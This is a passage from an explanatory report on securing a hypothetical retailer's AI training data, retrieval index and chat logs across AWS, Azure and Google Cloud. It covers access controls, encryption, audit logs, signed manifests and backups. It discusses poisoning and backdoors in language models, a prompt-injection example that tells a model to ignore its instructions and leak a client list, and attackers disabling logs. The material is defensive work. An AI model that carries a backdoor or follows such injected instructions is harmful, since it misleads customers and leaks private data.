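Whether cloud storage blocks public access by default depends on the provider and on the age of the storage. AWS turned the block on for all new buckets in April 2023, according to its *Heads-Up*, but its *ACCT.08* warns that someone could still expose an older bucket by mistake. Azure controls anonymous access through one setting on the storage account and another on the container, and Microsoft's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs* says that this access is off by default. Microsoft began turning off the account setting for new accounts in August 2023 and did not change existing accounts, according to a notice reposted in D365Hub's *Azure Storage updating some default security settings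 on new accounts* (2023). Google Cloud's similar block applies only if the customer enforces it on the bucket or on the organisation that owns it.

Anyone who can edit a bucket's policy may be able to give themselves permission to turn off that bucket's block on public access. AWS therefore recommends setting the block for the whole account, where changing one bucket's policy cannot remove it. If the block is turned off, any public rule it was overriding takes effect again, so the retailer should delete those rules too.

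The block has no effect on people with valid keys, and Google's version also leaves signed access links working.

### Separate roles for writing and training

Least-privilege roles reduce all three threats by limiting how many people and programs can reach each store. Besides keeping the training job from writing to the corpus, the retailer could give the earlier steps separate roles. The collection program would write only to the raw data, and the cleaning job would read the raw data and write to the corpus but not to the model files. An intruder who hijacked the cleaning job then couldn't replace a finished model.

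That intruder could still poison the corpus. Separate roles reduce the number of identities that can write to it, but they do not protect it from an intruder who controls one of those identities.

AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* shows how to write rules that stay in force despite later mistakes. An explicit deny in an AWS policy overrides any permission, including one added later. The retailer could deny writes to the corpus from every identity except the cleaning job. If a colleague later gave an analyst broad storage permissions, the analyst still could not edit the training data. However, an administrator with permission to edit the policy could remove the deny rule.

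Azure's account keys can let people bypass the limits of their roles. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* explains that some administrative roles give no direct access to stored data but let their holders retrieve these keys. An employee who manages storage settings could therefore read every chat log. To prevent this, the retailer could set Azure to reject requests that use account keys. The same administrators can reverse that setting, so the retailer would also need an organisation-wide policy that forbids this.

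Default roles can also be too broad. Google Cloud used to give many programs' default accounts the Editor role, which lets them create and delete resources in most of its services. It stopped doing this automatically for organisations created since 3 May 2024, but older organisations may still have accounts with this role.

A role that only uploads files may still need permission to decrypt. AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that a program needs this permission to send a large file in parts to a bucket that uses a key from AWS's key management service. The retailer can grant permission to decrypt without granting permission to fetch objects, so the program still cannot download the corpus.

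### Short-lived credentials

A stored key works until someone cancels it, whereas short-lived credentials expire on their own, often within hours. When a program runs in the cloud, the provider can recognise it and issue temporary credentials automatically, so developers never handle a secret they could leak.

Microsoft's *Configure access control for storage accounts* ranks this method, which Azure calls a managed identity, first for programs running in Azure. It ranks account keys last, for use only when nothing else works, but Azure accepts them unless the customer disallows them.

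Disallowing account keys also disables every signed link made with one. The link that Microsoft's AI researchers posted on GitHub would not have worked if their storage account had rejected account keys. Microsoft warns that several Azure services rely on these keys and would lose access too. The retailer would therefore need to check its logs for programs that use them before changing the setting. Public containers would stay public, because anonymous requests don't use a key.

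Customers can still create links with a user delegation SAS, which relies on a person's or program's Entra ID sign-in instead of the account key. Anyone who obtains an ordinary link of this type can use it until it expires. In February 2026, Microsoft began previewing a version that works only for one named identity (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). A stranger who found such a link on GitHub could not use it.

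Google Cloud stops organisations created since 3 May 2024 from making long-lived keys for service accounts, unless an administrator lifts the restriction. Since June 2024, it has disabled such keys by default when it finds them in public code. It can't disable a key whose leak it doesn't detect, such as one in a supplier's private logs.

Short-lived credentials reduce the risk of poisoning, tampering and disclosure, because a leaked key can lead to any of them. They help much less against an intruder who controls a running program, since the provider keeps issuing new credentials to that program.

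### Network limits

An administrator can also restrict a bucket to requests from certain network addresses or from the company's private cloud network. If someone copied the indexing job's credentials and used them from a home laptop, S3 would refuse the request. Network limits therefore complement short-lived credentials, which an intruder could otherwise use from anywhere until they expired.

The address ranges that a policy admits have to be narrow. AWS treats a policy as public if it admits a range broader than a "/8", so the public access block would still allow a rule that admitted a full /8, or about 16.8 million addresses.

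An intruder can get past the limits from inside the company's network, or by using administrative rights to loosen the firewall. Microsoft warns that intruders may also create a private connection to the storage. The retailer would also have to let its ticket-labelling company's network through, and anyone who broke into that company could then get through the same way.

Restricting which networks can reach a bucket does not prevent leaks through the assistant's answers, because the assistant reads the documents from inside the permitted network and passes what it finds to customers outside.

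### Approval by a second person

The controls described so far restrict who can change a dataset, but an authorised engineer, or an intruder using that engineer's account, can still make a bad change. Requiring a second person to approve changes makes this harder. The retailer's engineers could write new tickets to a staging bucket, and a program could copy them into the corpus after a colleague approved the batch. No engineer's account would then need permission to write to the corpus.

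AWS applies a similar principle to administration. In its example, one team controls the bucket and another controls the encryption key, so a mistake by either team alone does not expose the data. The NSA is less strict, asking whoever revises a dataset to digitally sign the revision. The signature shows who made the change, but nobody else has to approve it.

Approval is only as effective as the reviewer's check. A reviewer who reads a small random sample of tickets would probably miss the 90 or so poisoned ones that a fine-tuning attack might need. The reviewer could more usefully ask where the batch came from, why it was larger than usual, and whether anyone had expected it. These questions might expose an intruder's upload, but they wouldn't reveal poison in a batch from a trusted supplier.

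This control works better for reference documents and prompt templates. A reviewer who sees that one line of the returns policy has changed from 30 days to 90 can check with the manager responsible. The false-fact filters that researchers have tested often miss this kind of edit.

The program that copies approved files needs protection too, because anyone who can change its code or use its role can skip the approval. Employees must also be unable to use a second account to approve their own changes.

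### What encryption at rest does

Encryption at rest means the storage service scrambles data before writing it to disk and unscrambles it when someone reads it. S3 has done this for every new upload since January 2023, as AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* explains, and Google Cloud also does it by default. Azure customers cannot turn it off, according to Microsoft's *Explore Azure Storage security features*. Encryption at rest protects the retailer if someone steals a disk from the data centre.

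Encryption at rest doesn't protect against a request that the service accepts. AWS notes that anyone with the required permissions accesses encrypted and unencrypted objects the same way, and that signed links work for both. The files in 302.ai's open bucket were on Azure, so they were encrypted at rest the whole time.

Encryption can provide a second access check if the customer manages the key separately. The details differ between providers, so a company that switches could lose the check without noticing.

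On AWS, the customer can create a key in the key management service and give it its own policy. Anyone reading an object encrypted with that key then needs permission to decrypt with the key as well as permission to fetch the object. If the retailer's storage team opened the chat-log bucket to the wrong group, S3 would still refuse the group's requests, because the team in charge of the key had not authorised them. The retailer can also make the bucket reject any upload that doesn't use this key, so an intruder without permission to use it can't add poisoned files. This protection depends on separate teams controlling the bucket and the key, since an administrator who controls both can grant both permissions.

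Changing the bucket's settings doesn't re-encrypt the files already in it. The retailer would have to copy its existing chat logs back into the bucket under the new key, or the old files would lack the extra check.

With Google's customer-managed keys, a special account belonging to the storage service decrypts the file for any authorised requester. The requester needs no permission on the key, according to Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*. Azure also uses an identity linked to the storage account, according to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption*. On both services, someone mistakenly given permission to read a bucket or container could therefore read the files in it.

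Disabling the key can still help in an emergency. If the retailer knew that someone was copying its chat logs but not whose account they were using, it could disable the key to stop everyone from reading the logs. On Google Cloud, people with sufficient permission could still list and delete the files. The assistant would stop working if it needed data protected by that key.

Destroying an encryption key makes the files it protects permanently unreadable. This can be a useful way to delete data, but an intruder could also use it to destroy files the owner still needs. Google will not destroy a key that protects files in immutable storage until the files' retention period ends.

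None of these arrangements shows that the data is sound, because the service encrypts and decrypts poisoned tickets like any others.

### Document permissions outside the model

A RAG application searches its index under its own role, so the application itself has to decide which documents each user may see. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* tells teams to define clearly where this decision takes place.

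The indexing job usually splits each document into passages and copies the document's read permissions into a label on each passage. When someone asks a question, the application identifies them through the normal sign-in and filters the search to passages they may read, so the model never receives the others.

The application has to apply the filter before the model receives any text. AWS gives the example of a user who tells the model to ignore its instructions and output a confidential client list from its context. If the list isn't in the context, the model can't copy it from there, whatever the user writes.

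For the same reason, the filter has to be based on the user's verified sign-in. If the assistant chose the filter based on the conversation, a customer could claim to be a fraud investigator and might get the investigators' documents.

The labels can be wrong or out of date. If a manager marks a document as confidential on Monday but the index doesn't update until Tuesday, the assistant could quote the document to customers in the meantime. Someone who can write to the index could also change a label. AWS acknowledges that detailed permissions across many data sources are hard to provide, and recommends its own product, Amazon Q Business, which can apply them.

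The retailer has a simpler option, because its documents fall into two clear groups. It could keep one index for customers and another for staff, and give the public assistant a role that cannot read the staff index. Then an error in the application's filter would not expose the fraud guidance. A company with hundreds of overlapping teams would find separate indexes much harder to maintain.

When the assistant looks up a customer's records, such as an order, the program that fetches them should use the signed-in customer's account number, not one that the model supplies. Otherwise a customer could ask about a stranger's order and the model might pass on the request.

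Document permissions reduce disclosure through answers. They do not help against a false returns policy, which everyone is supposed to be able to read.

They also can't control what a fine-tuned model has memorised. Training mixes the influence of thousands of tickets into one set of parameters, with no record of which customer may see which part. The retailer should therefore assume that any user might obtain whatever the model retained, and decide what goes into the corpus accordingly.

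### Keeping less sensitive data

An intruder cannot steal data that the retailer never collected or has already deleted. Collecting and keeping less data limits the harm from a public bucket, a hijacked role or a model that repeats its training data, even if every access control fails.

NSA recommends that organisations first classify their data by sensitivity. The retailer might label its product pages as public, its fraud guidance as internal, and its tickets and chat logs as personal. A dataset that combined these would need the protection its most sensitive part requires. Classification does not stop an attacker by itself, but administrators can use it to decide which buckets need a separate key policy and which documents belong in the customers' index.

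The retailer could then ask what each use of the data requires. A model can learn to answer questions about late parcels without knowing customers' addresses, so the cleaning job could drop them. The job should also search tickets for passwords and access keys, which people sometimes paste into support requests. An administrator has to cancel any that belong to the retailer, and the retailer should warn any customer whose password or key is found.

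Masking replaces sensitive details and leaves the rest of the text usable. NSA describes a form in which the replacements are realistic but false and keep the overall distribution of values. "Maria Lopez in Leeds" might become "Anna Shaw in York" throughout a ticket, so the model still gets examples of how staff use names and places. Masking can fail when the remaining text identifies the customer. For example, neighbours could recognise someone from a complaint about a wedding dress that arrived after the wedding, even with every name changed. If the retailer keeps a list linking the false names to the real ones, that list also needs protection.

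The assistant needs a real order number to find an order, so it can't work entirely with masked data. The retailer could mask the copy that goes into the training corpus and keep the live order records under stricter access rules.

Deletion limits how much an intruder can take at once. If the retailer deletes chat messages after 90 days, its log holds far less than one going back five years. NSA's advice on secure deletion concerns physical drives, which organisations should erase before reusing or discarding. A cloud customer doesn't handle the drives, so it has to delete all copies of the data through the storage service or destroy the key that protects them.

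The NSA also recommends keeping training data in a signed database that only accepts additions, which makes hidden changes difficult. However, it acknowledges that organisations may need to delete old material. The retailer would face this conflict whenever a customer asked it to erase their tickets. It could record each deletion in the database's history without keeping the deleted text.

These measures do little against tampering. Collecting from fewer sources gives attackers fewer places to insert poisoned data, but masking a poisoned ticket changes only the names and leaves the rest of the text as it was.

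### Differential privacy

Masking removes details that somebody recognised as sensitive. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the finished model, whatever the record contains. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this holds for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible models:

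Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one ticket can only slightly change the probability of getting any particular kind of model. The privacy budget, ε, limits this change, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ is a very small allowance for cases that break the limit.

Suppose a model trained without a certain ticket would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the customer's address in response to a given prompt. If ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, including the ticket can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%. Knowing that a model uses differential privacy is therefore of little use without knowing the value of ε.

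The usual way to train such a model is to cap how far each example can move the parameters in one update, then add random noise to the combined update. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but it also hides real patterns that appear in only a few. The retailer's assistant might therefore still handle late parcels well but learn less about an unusual fault in one product.

NSA acknowledges this trade-off between accuracy and protection against membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. It also warns that the computation required may limit the use of privacy techniques. A company with 20,000 tickets would probably lose more accuracy than one with 20 million, because the same amount of noise is larger relative to what a model can learn from a small dataset. For the retailer, removing addresses and duplicates is a first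 step that takes less computation.

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a customer has five tickets and ε is 1, the limit on the combined effect of all five is e^5, or about 148, compared with about 2.7 for one ticket. The retailer could treat all of one customer's tickets as a single record, but it would have to add more noise to keep the same ε.

Capping each example's influence does not prevent poisoning, because an attacker can add more examples. For 90 poisoned tickets with ε at 1, the limit on their combined influence is a factor of e^90, a 40-digit number, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The noise could still make some attacks less reliable in practice. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the original tickets, which anyone with access to the bucket can still read.

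### Vetting data, and the problem of scale

Access controls can't keep out poisoned data that an organisation collects by mistake, so NSA also recommends checking the data itself. It tells organisations to ask suppliers for certificates, use authoritative sources where they can, and verify datasets before storing them. It also suggests removing statistically unusual examples before each training run.

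The retailer could follow much of this advice for its own tickets, because it knows which system produced them and can check each one against real orders. That check would expose an invented ticket with no matching order, but it would miss a misleading ticket from a real customer.

A company that trains on billions of web pages can't check its data this way. The NSA acknowledges that web-crawled datasets have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with the downloaded copy. It suggests relying on agreement between sources, such as trusting an image's caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison more sites, but the company would also discard accurate information that appears on only one. Agreement is weaker evidence when someone can automatically post the same claim in thousands of comment sections, which Graf and colleagues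 consider feasible.

The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust. It says that precise filtering methods are currently impractical to prescribe for developers of large models, and calls the work a "best-effort endeavor". If the retailer starts from another company's model, it depends on that developer's efforts. A supplier's certificate would cover only poison that the supplier knew about.

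Later experiments cast doubt on two of NSA's suggestions. NSA proposed adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this barely weakened Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack and strengthened the one that Clarke and colleagues tested. It also suggested filtering the dataset, which did not reliably stop Draganov and colleagues' attack.

Microsoft recommends scanning uploads for malware before they enter a training pipeline as a way to prevent poisoning. A malware scan could catch a file designed to attack the job that opens it, and the intrusion at Hugging Face is a good reason to run one. It is unlikely to catch a poisoned support ticket, which contains ordinary sentences and no harmful code.

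AWS describes a more direct test, in which organisations poison a copy of their own data to see how the model behaves and then improve their filters. The retailer could add 90 false tickets to a copy of its corpus and check whether its cleaning job or its reviewers caught them. Passing would show that they could catch that kind of poison, though an attacker might choose another.

### Controls compared

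The entries in this table are based on how each control works, not on measurements of how often it prevents attacks. "Other tampering" means unauthorised changes to anything except the training corpus.

| Control | Poisoning | Other tampering | Disclosure | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access block | Stops anonymous uploads | Stops anonymous changes | Stops anonymous downloads | Valid keys and signed links |
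| Least privilege, with separate roles for writing and training | Limits who can write to the corpus | Limits who can change each store | Limits who can read each store | A hijacked role that has the permission |
| Short-lived credentials | Make old leaked credentials useless | Same | Same | An intruder inside a running program |
| Network limits | Block stolen credentials used from outside | Same | Same | An intruder inside the network |
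| Second-person approval | Can catch unexpected batches | Works well for short documents and templates | No effect | Careless review, or poison from a trusted source |
| Default encryption at rest | No effect | No effect | Protects stolen disks | Any request with valid permission |
| Separate key policy on AWS | Can block uploads by people without access to the key | Same for uploads | Blocks reading by people without access to the key | An identity with both permissions |
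| Document-level permissions | No effect | No effect | Keep restricted documents out of answers | Wrong labels, or text the model memorised |
| Collecting less, masking and deletion | Fewer sources to poison | Little effect | Leave less to steal | Details that identify someone from context |
| Differential privacy | Little guaranteed protection | No effect | Limits what the model reveals about one record | Direct reading of the store, or many related records |
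| Vetting sources and content | Removes some poison | Can catch some false documents | No effect | Plausible text from a trusted source |

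## How can logs and integrity checks reveal tampering?

Some tampering will get past the access controls, because a storage service can't distinguish an intruder with a valid key from the key's owner. The retailer then needs to find out which files changed and who changed them. Logs record the requests that people and programs make to the storage. Integrity checks compare the files with approved versions.

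### Settings logs and object-level logs

A settings log records changes to the storage itself, such as creating a bucket, editing its access policy or giving someone a role. An object-level log records each read, upload and deletion of a file. If an intruder gave a new account permission to write to the reference documents and then replaced the returns policy, the settings log would record the new permission, but only the object-level log would record the replacement.

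AWS, Azure and Google Cloud turn on the settings log by default but leave the object-level log for storage off. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* attributes this default to the size of object-level logs, and AWS's *Logging data events* warns that they are often high-volume and cost extra. In *Cloud forensics*, Azed, Dreymann and P (2025) warn Microsoft's customers that they may lose evidence of an intrusion if they haven't turned on the storage logs beforehand.

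| Provider | Settings log | Object-level log for storage | Charge for the object-level log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | On by default, with the last 90 days free to view | Off by default | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage |
| Azure | On by default and free for 90 days; customers cannot edit or delete entries | Off by default | Depends on the volume and how long the customer keeps it |
| Google Cloud | Always on | Off by default | May add to the customer's logging bill |

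The cost can be low. At AWS's price, a training job that read each of the retailer's 20,000 tickets as a separate file would add two cents to the bill. A busy application costs more. In one of AWS's examples, 300 million events a month cost $300.

The retailer can reduce the bill by logging only some buckets or operations. A log of writes would record tampering with the training corpus. For the chat logs, the retailer would need to log reads too, or it couldn't find out who had copied them.

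Object-level logs are incomplete even when they are turned on. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* explains that they leave out access to public objects, so they would not have shown WotNot who downloaded files from its open bucket. Google offers separate usage logs to track that access. The audit logs also omit the user's email and network address for some browser downloads.

If the retailer stored all 20,000 tickets in one large file, the log would show that someone had replaced the file but not which tickets had changed.

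### What investigators can learn from each log

Azed and colleagues describe a case in which someone signs in to an employee's account, "Bob", from an unexpected location. Azure's settings log shows that Bob's account then gave storage permissions to another account, "Hacker2". The storage log shows that Hacker2 read three files. With the settings log alone, investigators would know only what Hacker2 could have read, and would have to respond as if all of it had been stolen.

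After an incident at the retailer, only object-level logs could answer questions such as these:

- Which chat logs did the intruder download, and which customers should the retailer therefore warn?
- Did anyone overwrite a training file before the last training run, so that the current model may have learned from it?
- Which account, key or link made the change, and from which network address?
- What else did the same intruder open or change?

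Azure's storage log can help investigators trace requests an intruder made with a signed access link, known as a shared access signature (SAS). Azure doesn't record the creation of an ordinary SAS link, but the log includes a hash of the link's signature with each request that uses it. Investigators can use the hash to group the requests, even if they came from different addresses. For a user delegation SAS, the log also records who requested the key that signed it.

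Log entries can mislead an investigator who reads only some of them. When someone uses an account key in Azure Storage Explorer, Microsoft's file-management program, the log records the first listing of files under the key but later downloads under a shared access signature (SAS). An investigator who looked only at the downloads might spend days searching for a leaked SAS link without disabling the stolen key.

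Storage logs record that someone overwrote the returns policy at 2:14 a.m., but not that "30 days" became "90 days". Staff need an earlier copy of the file to see the edit, and the assistant's conversations to find out which customers received the wrong answer.

AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* works through a hypothetical case in which an intruder uploads false information to a Bedrock knowledge base's S3 bucket. AWS suggests checking Bedrock events, including the creation of a data source and searches of the knowledge base. The upload itself is an S3 operation, so it would appear only in the object-level log.

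Bedrock's log of prompts and responses is also off by default. AWS recommends turning it on, but acknowledges that some organisations may not want to store sensitive information that users type. The retailer already keeps a chat log, so it could use that instead of creating a second store of personal data.

### When an intruder turns off the logs

An intruder with enough permissions can turn off logging before doing anything else. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, cites the hacking group APT29, which disabled auditing on selected Microsoft 365 accounts before stealing their email. Although that case involved email rather than storage, MITRE describes the same method for AWS's logs.

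Turning off an object-level log changes the settings, so it should appear in the settings log. Customers can't turn off Google Cloud's settings log, and according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, nobody can change or delete entries in Azure's settings log. MITRE advises defenders to look for commands that stop, delete or redirect logging, especially from privileged accounts, and for logs that suddenly stop receiving entries.

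An alert may still come too late to prevent damage. Azure's log entries about settings usually become available 3 to 20 minutes after the event, and an intruder could copy or edit many tickets in that time. MITRE also advises limiting permission to change logging policies to the people who need it. The retailer could go further and send copies of its logs to a separate account, where its storage administrators can't alter them.

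Copies also help investigate old incidents. AWS's free history and Azure's free settings log both go back only 90 days, but the link that Microsoft's AI researchers posted on GitHub was public for almost three years. Azure customers can keep exported entries for up to 12 years.

Microsoft's paid monitoring service, Defender for Storage, detects threats without needing the customer's storage logs. It alerts on events such as unusually large downloads or access from an unfamiliar program. These alerts are better at catching theft than careful poisoning, since someone who rewrites 90 tickets with an engineer's usual program may do nothing unusual enough to trigger one.

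A missing log entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. Microsoft's *Storage Analytics logging* warns that Azure's older storage logs may be incomplete, and Microsoft recommends its newer logs instead. Integrity checks avoid this problem because they examine the files themselves.

### A signed manifest, step by step

A signed manifest is a list of a dataset's files and their cryptographic hashes, signed by whoever approved them. The retailer could use one as follows:

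1. **Hash each file.** Once a reviewer has approved the corpus, a program computes a hash of every file and writes the file's path and hash to a list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the same kind of list for model files.
2. **Sign the list.** The reviewer signs the list with a private key that is not in the bucket. A program with the matching public key can then confirm that this reviewer signed this exact list.
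3. **Verify before training.** The training job checks the signature first, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes the same order.
4. **Stop if a check fails.** NSA tells organisations to abort the training run if their database fails its certificate check, and then audit the whole database to find the changes.

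The table shows four possible results, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ticket-0001 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Unchanged |
| ticket-0002 | a94b | 03d8 | Someone altered the file, so training stops |
| ticket-0003 | 5f20 | No file | Someone deleted or moved the file, so training stops |
| ticket-0004 | Not listed | e6b7 | Someone added the file, so training stops |

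The last row is easy to overlook. A program that checked only the listed files would miss an extra file, which the training job might then read. Adding a file is also the simplest way to poison a corpus.

An intruder who can write to the bucket may also be able to edit the list of hashes. They could then change a ticket, compute its new hash and put that in the list. If the reviewer has signed the list, the edited version would fail the signature check unless the intruder also had the reviewer's private key.

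The training job must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer. Otherwise an intruder could sign a poisoned corpus with a different key and pass the check. With the signing tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person verifying a model therefore specifies the signer they expect.

If the job checks all the files at noon and starts reading them an hour later, someone could also change a file in between. To prevent this, the job could copy the files to storage that nobody else can write to, then check and train on that copy. An intruder who controls the job's code can remove the check, so the code needs protection too.

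Free tools can do most of this work. Sigstore, a project for signing software, developed its model-signing tool with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF (2025) thanked contributors from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM when it announced a shared specification for model signatures. These contributions don't show how many companies check signatures before they train or run a model.

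The tools were designed for finished models, but a talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, described extending them to datasets, with one manifest for everything. The retailer could use the same method to detect whether someone had replaced a finished model file. The indexing job could also verify a manifest of the reference documents before each sync, although staff would then have to sign a new manifest every time they edited a policy.

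After its July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face reported that it had verified its software packages as clean. For public models and datasets, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker claim. It did not explain how it had checked either group. A company with a signed manifest of hashes for every dataset could recompute the hashes and find out whether any file had changed since approval.

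Hugging Face also cancelled and replaced the credentials involved, began replacing others as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Checking files without replacing credentials would give little lasting assurance, because someone with a working token could alter a file after it was checked. If the retailer's signing key might be among the stolen secrets, its staff would have to replace it too and re-examine everything signed since the theft.

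### Append-only provenance records

A manifest describes one version of a dataset. A provenance record also shows where the data came from and what has happened to it since. For one batch of the retailer's tickets, it might show that a labelling company delivered the batch on 3 March, that the cleaning job removed 212 duplicates the next day, and that a named engineer approved the result.

NSA recommends a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but not edit or remove old ones. When someone makes a lasting change to an item, the new version becomes a new entry with a note of what changed.

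One way to make such a record is to link each entry to the one before it. AWS offers this for its CloudTrail logs. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail writes and signs an hourly digest containing the names and hashes of the log files delivered in the last hour and the signature of the previous digest.

To check the logs, a program starts with the newest digest in the chosen period. It verifies that the digest came from the right location, checks its signature, and compares the hash of each log file with the hash listed in the digest. It then repeats these steps for the previous digest, and so on back through the period.

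Editing a log file would cause a hash mismatch. Deleting the file would leave its name in the digest with no matching file, and deleting the digest as well would break the chain of digests. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes undetected changes as computationally infeasible. Validation doesn't prevent deletion, but it lets investigators identify the hours for which they no longer have reliable evidence.

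If the retailer learned in June that the labelling company had been compromised in March, the provenance record would show which tickets came from that company and which models had trained on them. The talk at SciPy gave this as a reason to sign datasets and models together, since a company could find the models affected by a poisoned dataset before deploying them. Without this record, the retailer might have to discard the whole corpus.

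A linked record protects entries from later changes, but it doesn't stop someone from entering false information in the first place. If an engineer writes that a batch came from the support system when it came from an unknown website, the record will preserve that false statement.

### Checking the content of approved data

Manifests have the same limit. A signature and matching hashes prove that a file hasn't changed since the reviewer approved it. If the approved corpus already held 90 poisoned tickets, the files would pass the check before every training run. The NSA similarly says that content credentials, which are signed details of a media file's origin and edits, give useful context but can't establish whether the content is true.

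Somebody therefore has to examine the content before signing, and few organisations can read all of it. Suppose a company has 2 million documents and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. If N is the number of documents, K the number poisoned and n the number in a random sample, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is approximately:

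P = 1 − (1 − K/N)^n

The fraction K/N is the chance that any one document is poisoned, here 1 in 8,000. The term in brackets is the chance that a document is clean, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that the whole sample is clean. For a sample of 1,000, P is about 12%, so the reviewers would most likely see no poison.

To find the sample size for a chosen P, the formula can be rearranged:

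n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − K/N)

For a 95% chance, n is about 24,000. At one minute per document, that is 400 hours of reading, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. Random characters after a trigger phrase would look odd to most people, but a support ticket that mentions a 90-day returns period might not. If reviewers recognised only half of the poisoned documents they read, they would need a sample of about 48,000 documents. If the poison looked entirely normal, even reading the whole corpus would not reveal it.

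For a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, the sample must be roughly three times N/K, where N is the number of documents in the corpus and K is the number poisoned. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may stay about the same as a corpus grows. If so, the reviewers' work grows in proportion to the corpus. The retailer has less to review because its corpus is small. If 90 of its 20,000 tickets were poisoned, a sample of about 660 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one person could read that many in 11 hours.

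Provenance records can greatly reduce the number of documents a reviewer needs to sample. If all 250 poisoned documents arrived in one batch of 10,000, a reviewer would need to read only about 120 documents from that batch for the same 95% chance. A company that samples every new batch separately has a good chance of catching this attack, but an attacker could avoid most of the extra scrutiny by spreading the documents over many batches.

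After finding one poisoned document, the reviewers would still have to look for others by searching for similar text and by using the provenance record and object-level logs to find everything from the same source or account.

### Automated detection and false alarms

A program can examine all 2 million documents, but when poison is so rare, most of the documents it flags can be clean. Rai's detector for hidden instructions caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. At those rates, it would catch about 248 of the 250 poisoned documents but also flag about 52,000 clean ones, so only about one in 210 flagged documents would be poisoned.

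Such a detector would still save reviewers a lot of work. They would have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned document if they read a random sample of about 630 flagged documents, instead of 24,000 from the whole corpus. The company could also discard everything the detector flagged and lose less than 3% of its data, though it might lose a much larger share of some unusual but legitimate kinds of text.

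These figures are probably too optimistic for training data, because Rai designed the detector for documents retrieved in answer to a question and tested it on attacks like those it was trained on. The detector also missed nearly all false statements written as ordinary prose, and a poisoned ticket might be written that way.

The search for statistical outliers that NSA recommends should help detect crude poison, such as the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents. It is much less useful against an attacker who copies the style of real tickets. The retailer could use automated detection to choose which tickets people read first, but a clean result would not justify skipping the random sample.

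### Do sudden changes point to an attack?

NSA also suggests watching how a model's performance changes over time. Performance normally declines because of data drift, where the data a model receives grows less like its training data. For instance, customers may start asking about products that didn't exist when the retailer trained its model. NSA considers gradual changes more likely to come from drift and abrupt, dramatic ones more likely to come from an attack, because intruders often aim for quick and significant effects.

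The rule works for some attacks. If someone scrambled thousands of tickets, the next model would perform noticeably worse. If someone replaced the returns policy, answers about returns would change right after the next sync, and a program that asked the assistant the same 50 questions every hour could detect the change.

A backdoor is designed not to cause a gradual decline or sudden drop in performance. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, for example, scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a team that monitored only those scores would not notice the backdoor.

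Slow poisoning could also look like drift. An attacker who rated bad answers highly for several months might shift the retailer's model slightly with each round of fine-tuning. Following NSA's rule, the retailer would probably treat the change as ordinary drift and retrain the model on its latest conversations, which would include more of the attacker's.

Harmless events can cause abrupt changes too. NSA's examples of drift include a company merger and a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, either of which could change a model's inputs overnight. A sudden change is still a good reason for the retailer to check its logs and manifests, but steady performance is very weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data.

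## What can backups restore after tampering, and what can they not?

Once the retailer knows someone has altered its files, it needs unaltered copies to restore. Whether it still has any depends on the intruder's permissions and how long the tampering went unnoticed.

Deleting files and encrypting them for ransom are also forms of tampering. Backups work well against this kind of damage because the victim usually notices it quickly and knows that yesterday's copy was sound. Poisoning is harder to undo, since an automatic backup copies poisoned tickets along with clean ones.

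### The ransom campaign of January 2025

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes an extortion campaign against two organisations that kept data in S3. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, named the attackers Codefinger. They used leaked or stolen AWS keys with permission to read and write objects.

S3 has an encryption option in which the customer sends its own key with each request, and AWS discards the key after using it. The attackers overwrote the victims' files with copies encrypted under a key that only they held. They also set a rule to delete the files within seven days and left notes demanding payment in Bitcoin. AWS's logs kept only a code derived from the key, and nobody could use that code to decrypt the files.

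Removing the stolen keys' delete permission would not have prevented the encryption, because the attackers overwrote the files. To set the seven-day deadline, they needed a separate permission to change lifecycle rules, which control when S3 deletes files automatically.

Victims who had turned on versioning could restore their data after attackers encrypted it, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025). Halcyon considers recovery impossible without the attackers' key, which is true of the encrypted copies.

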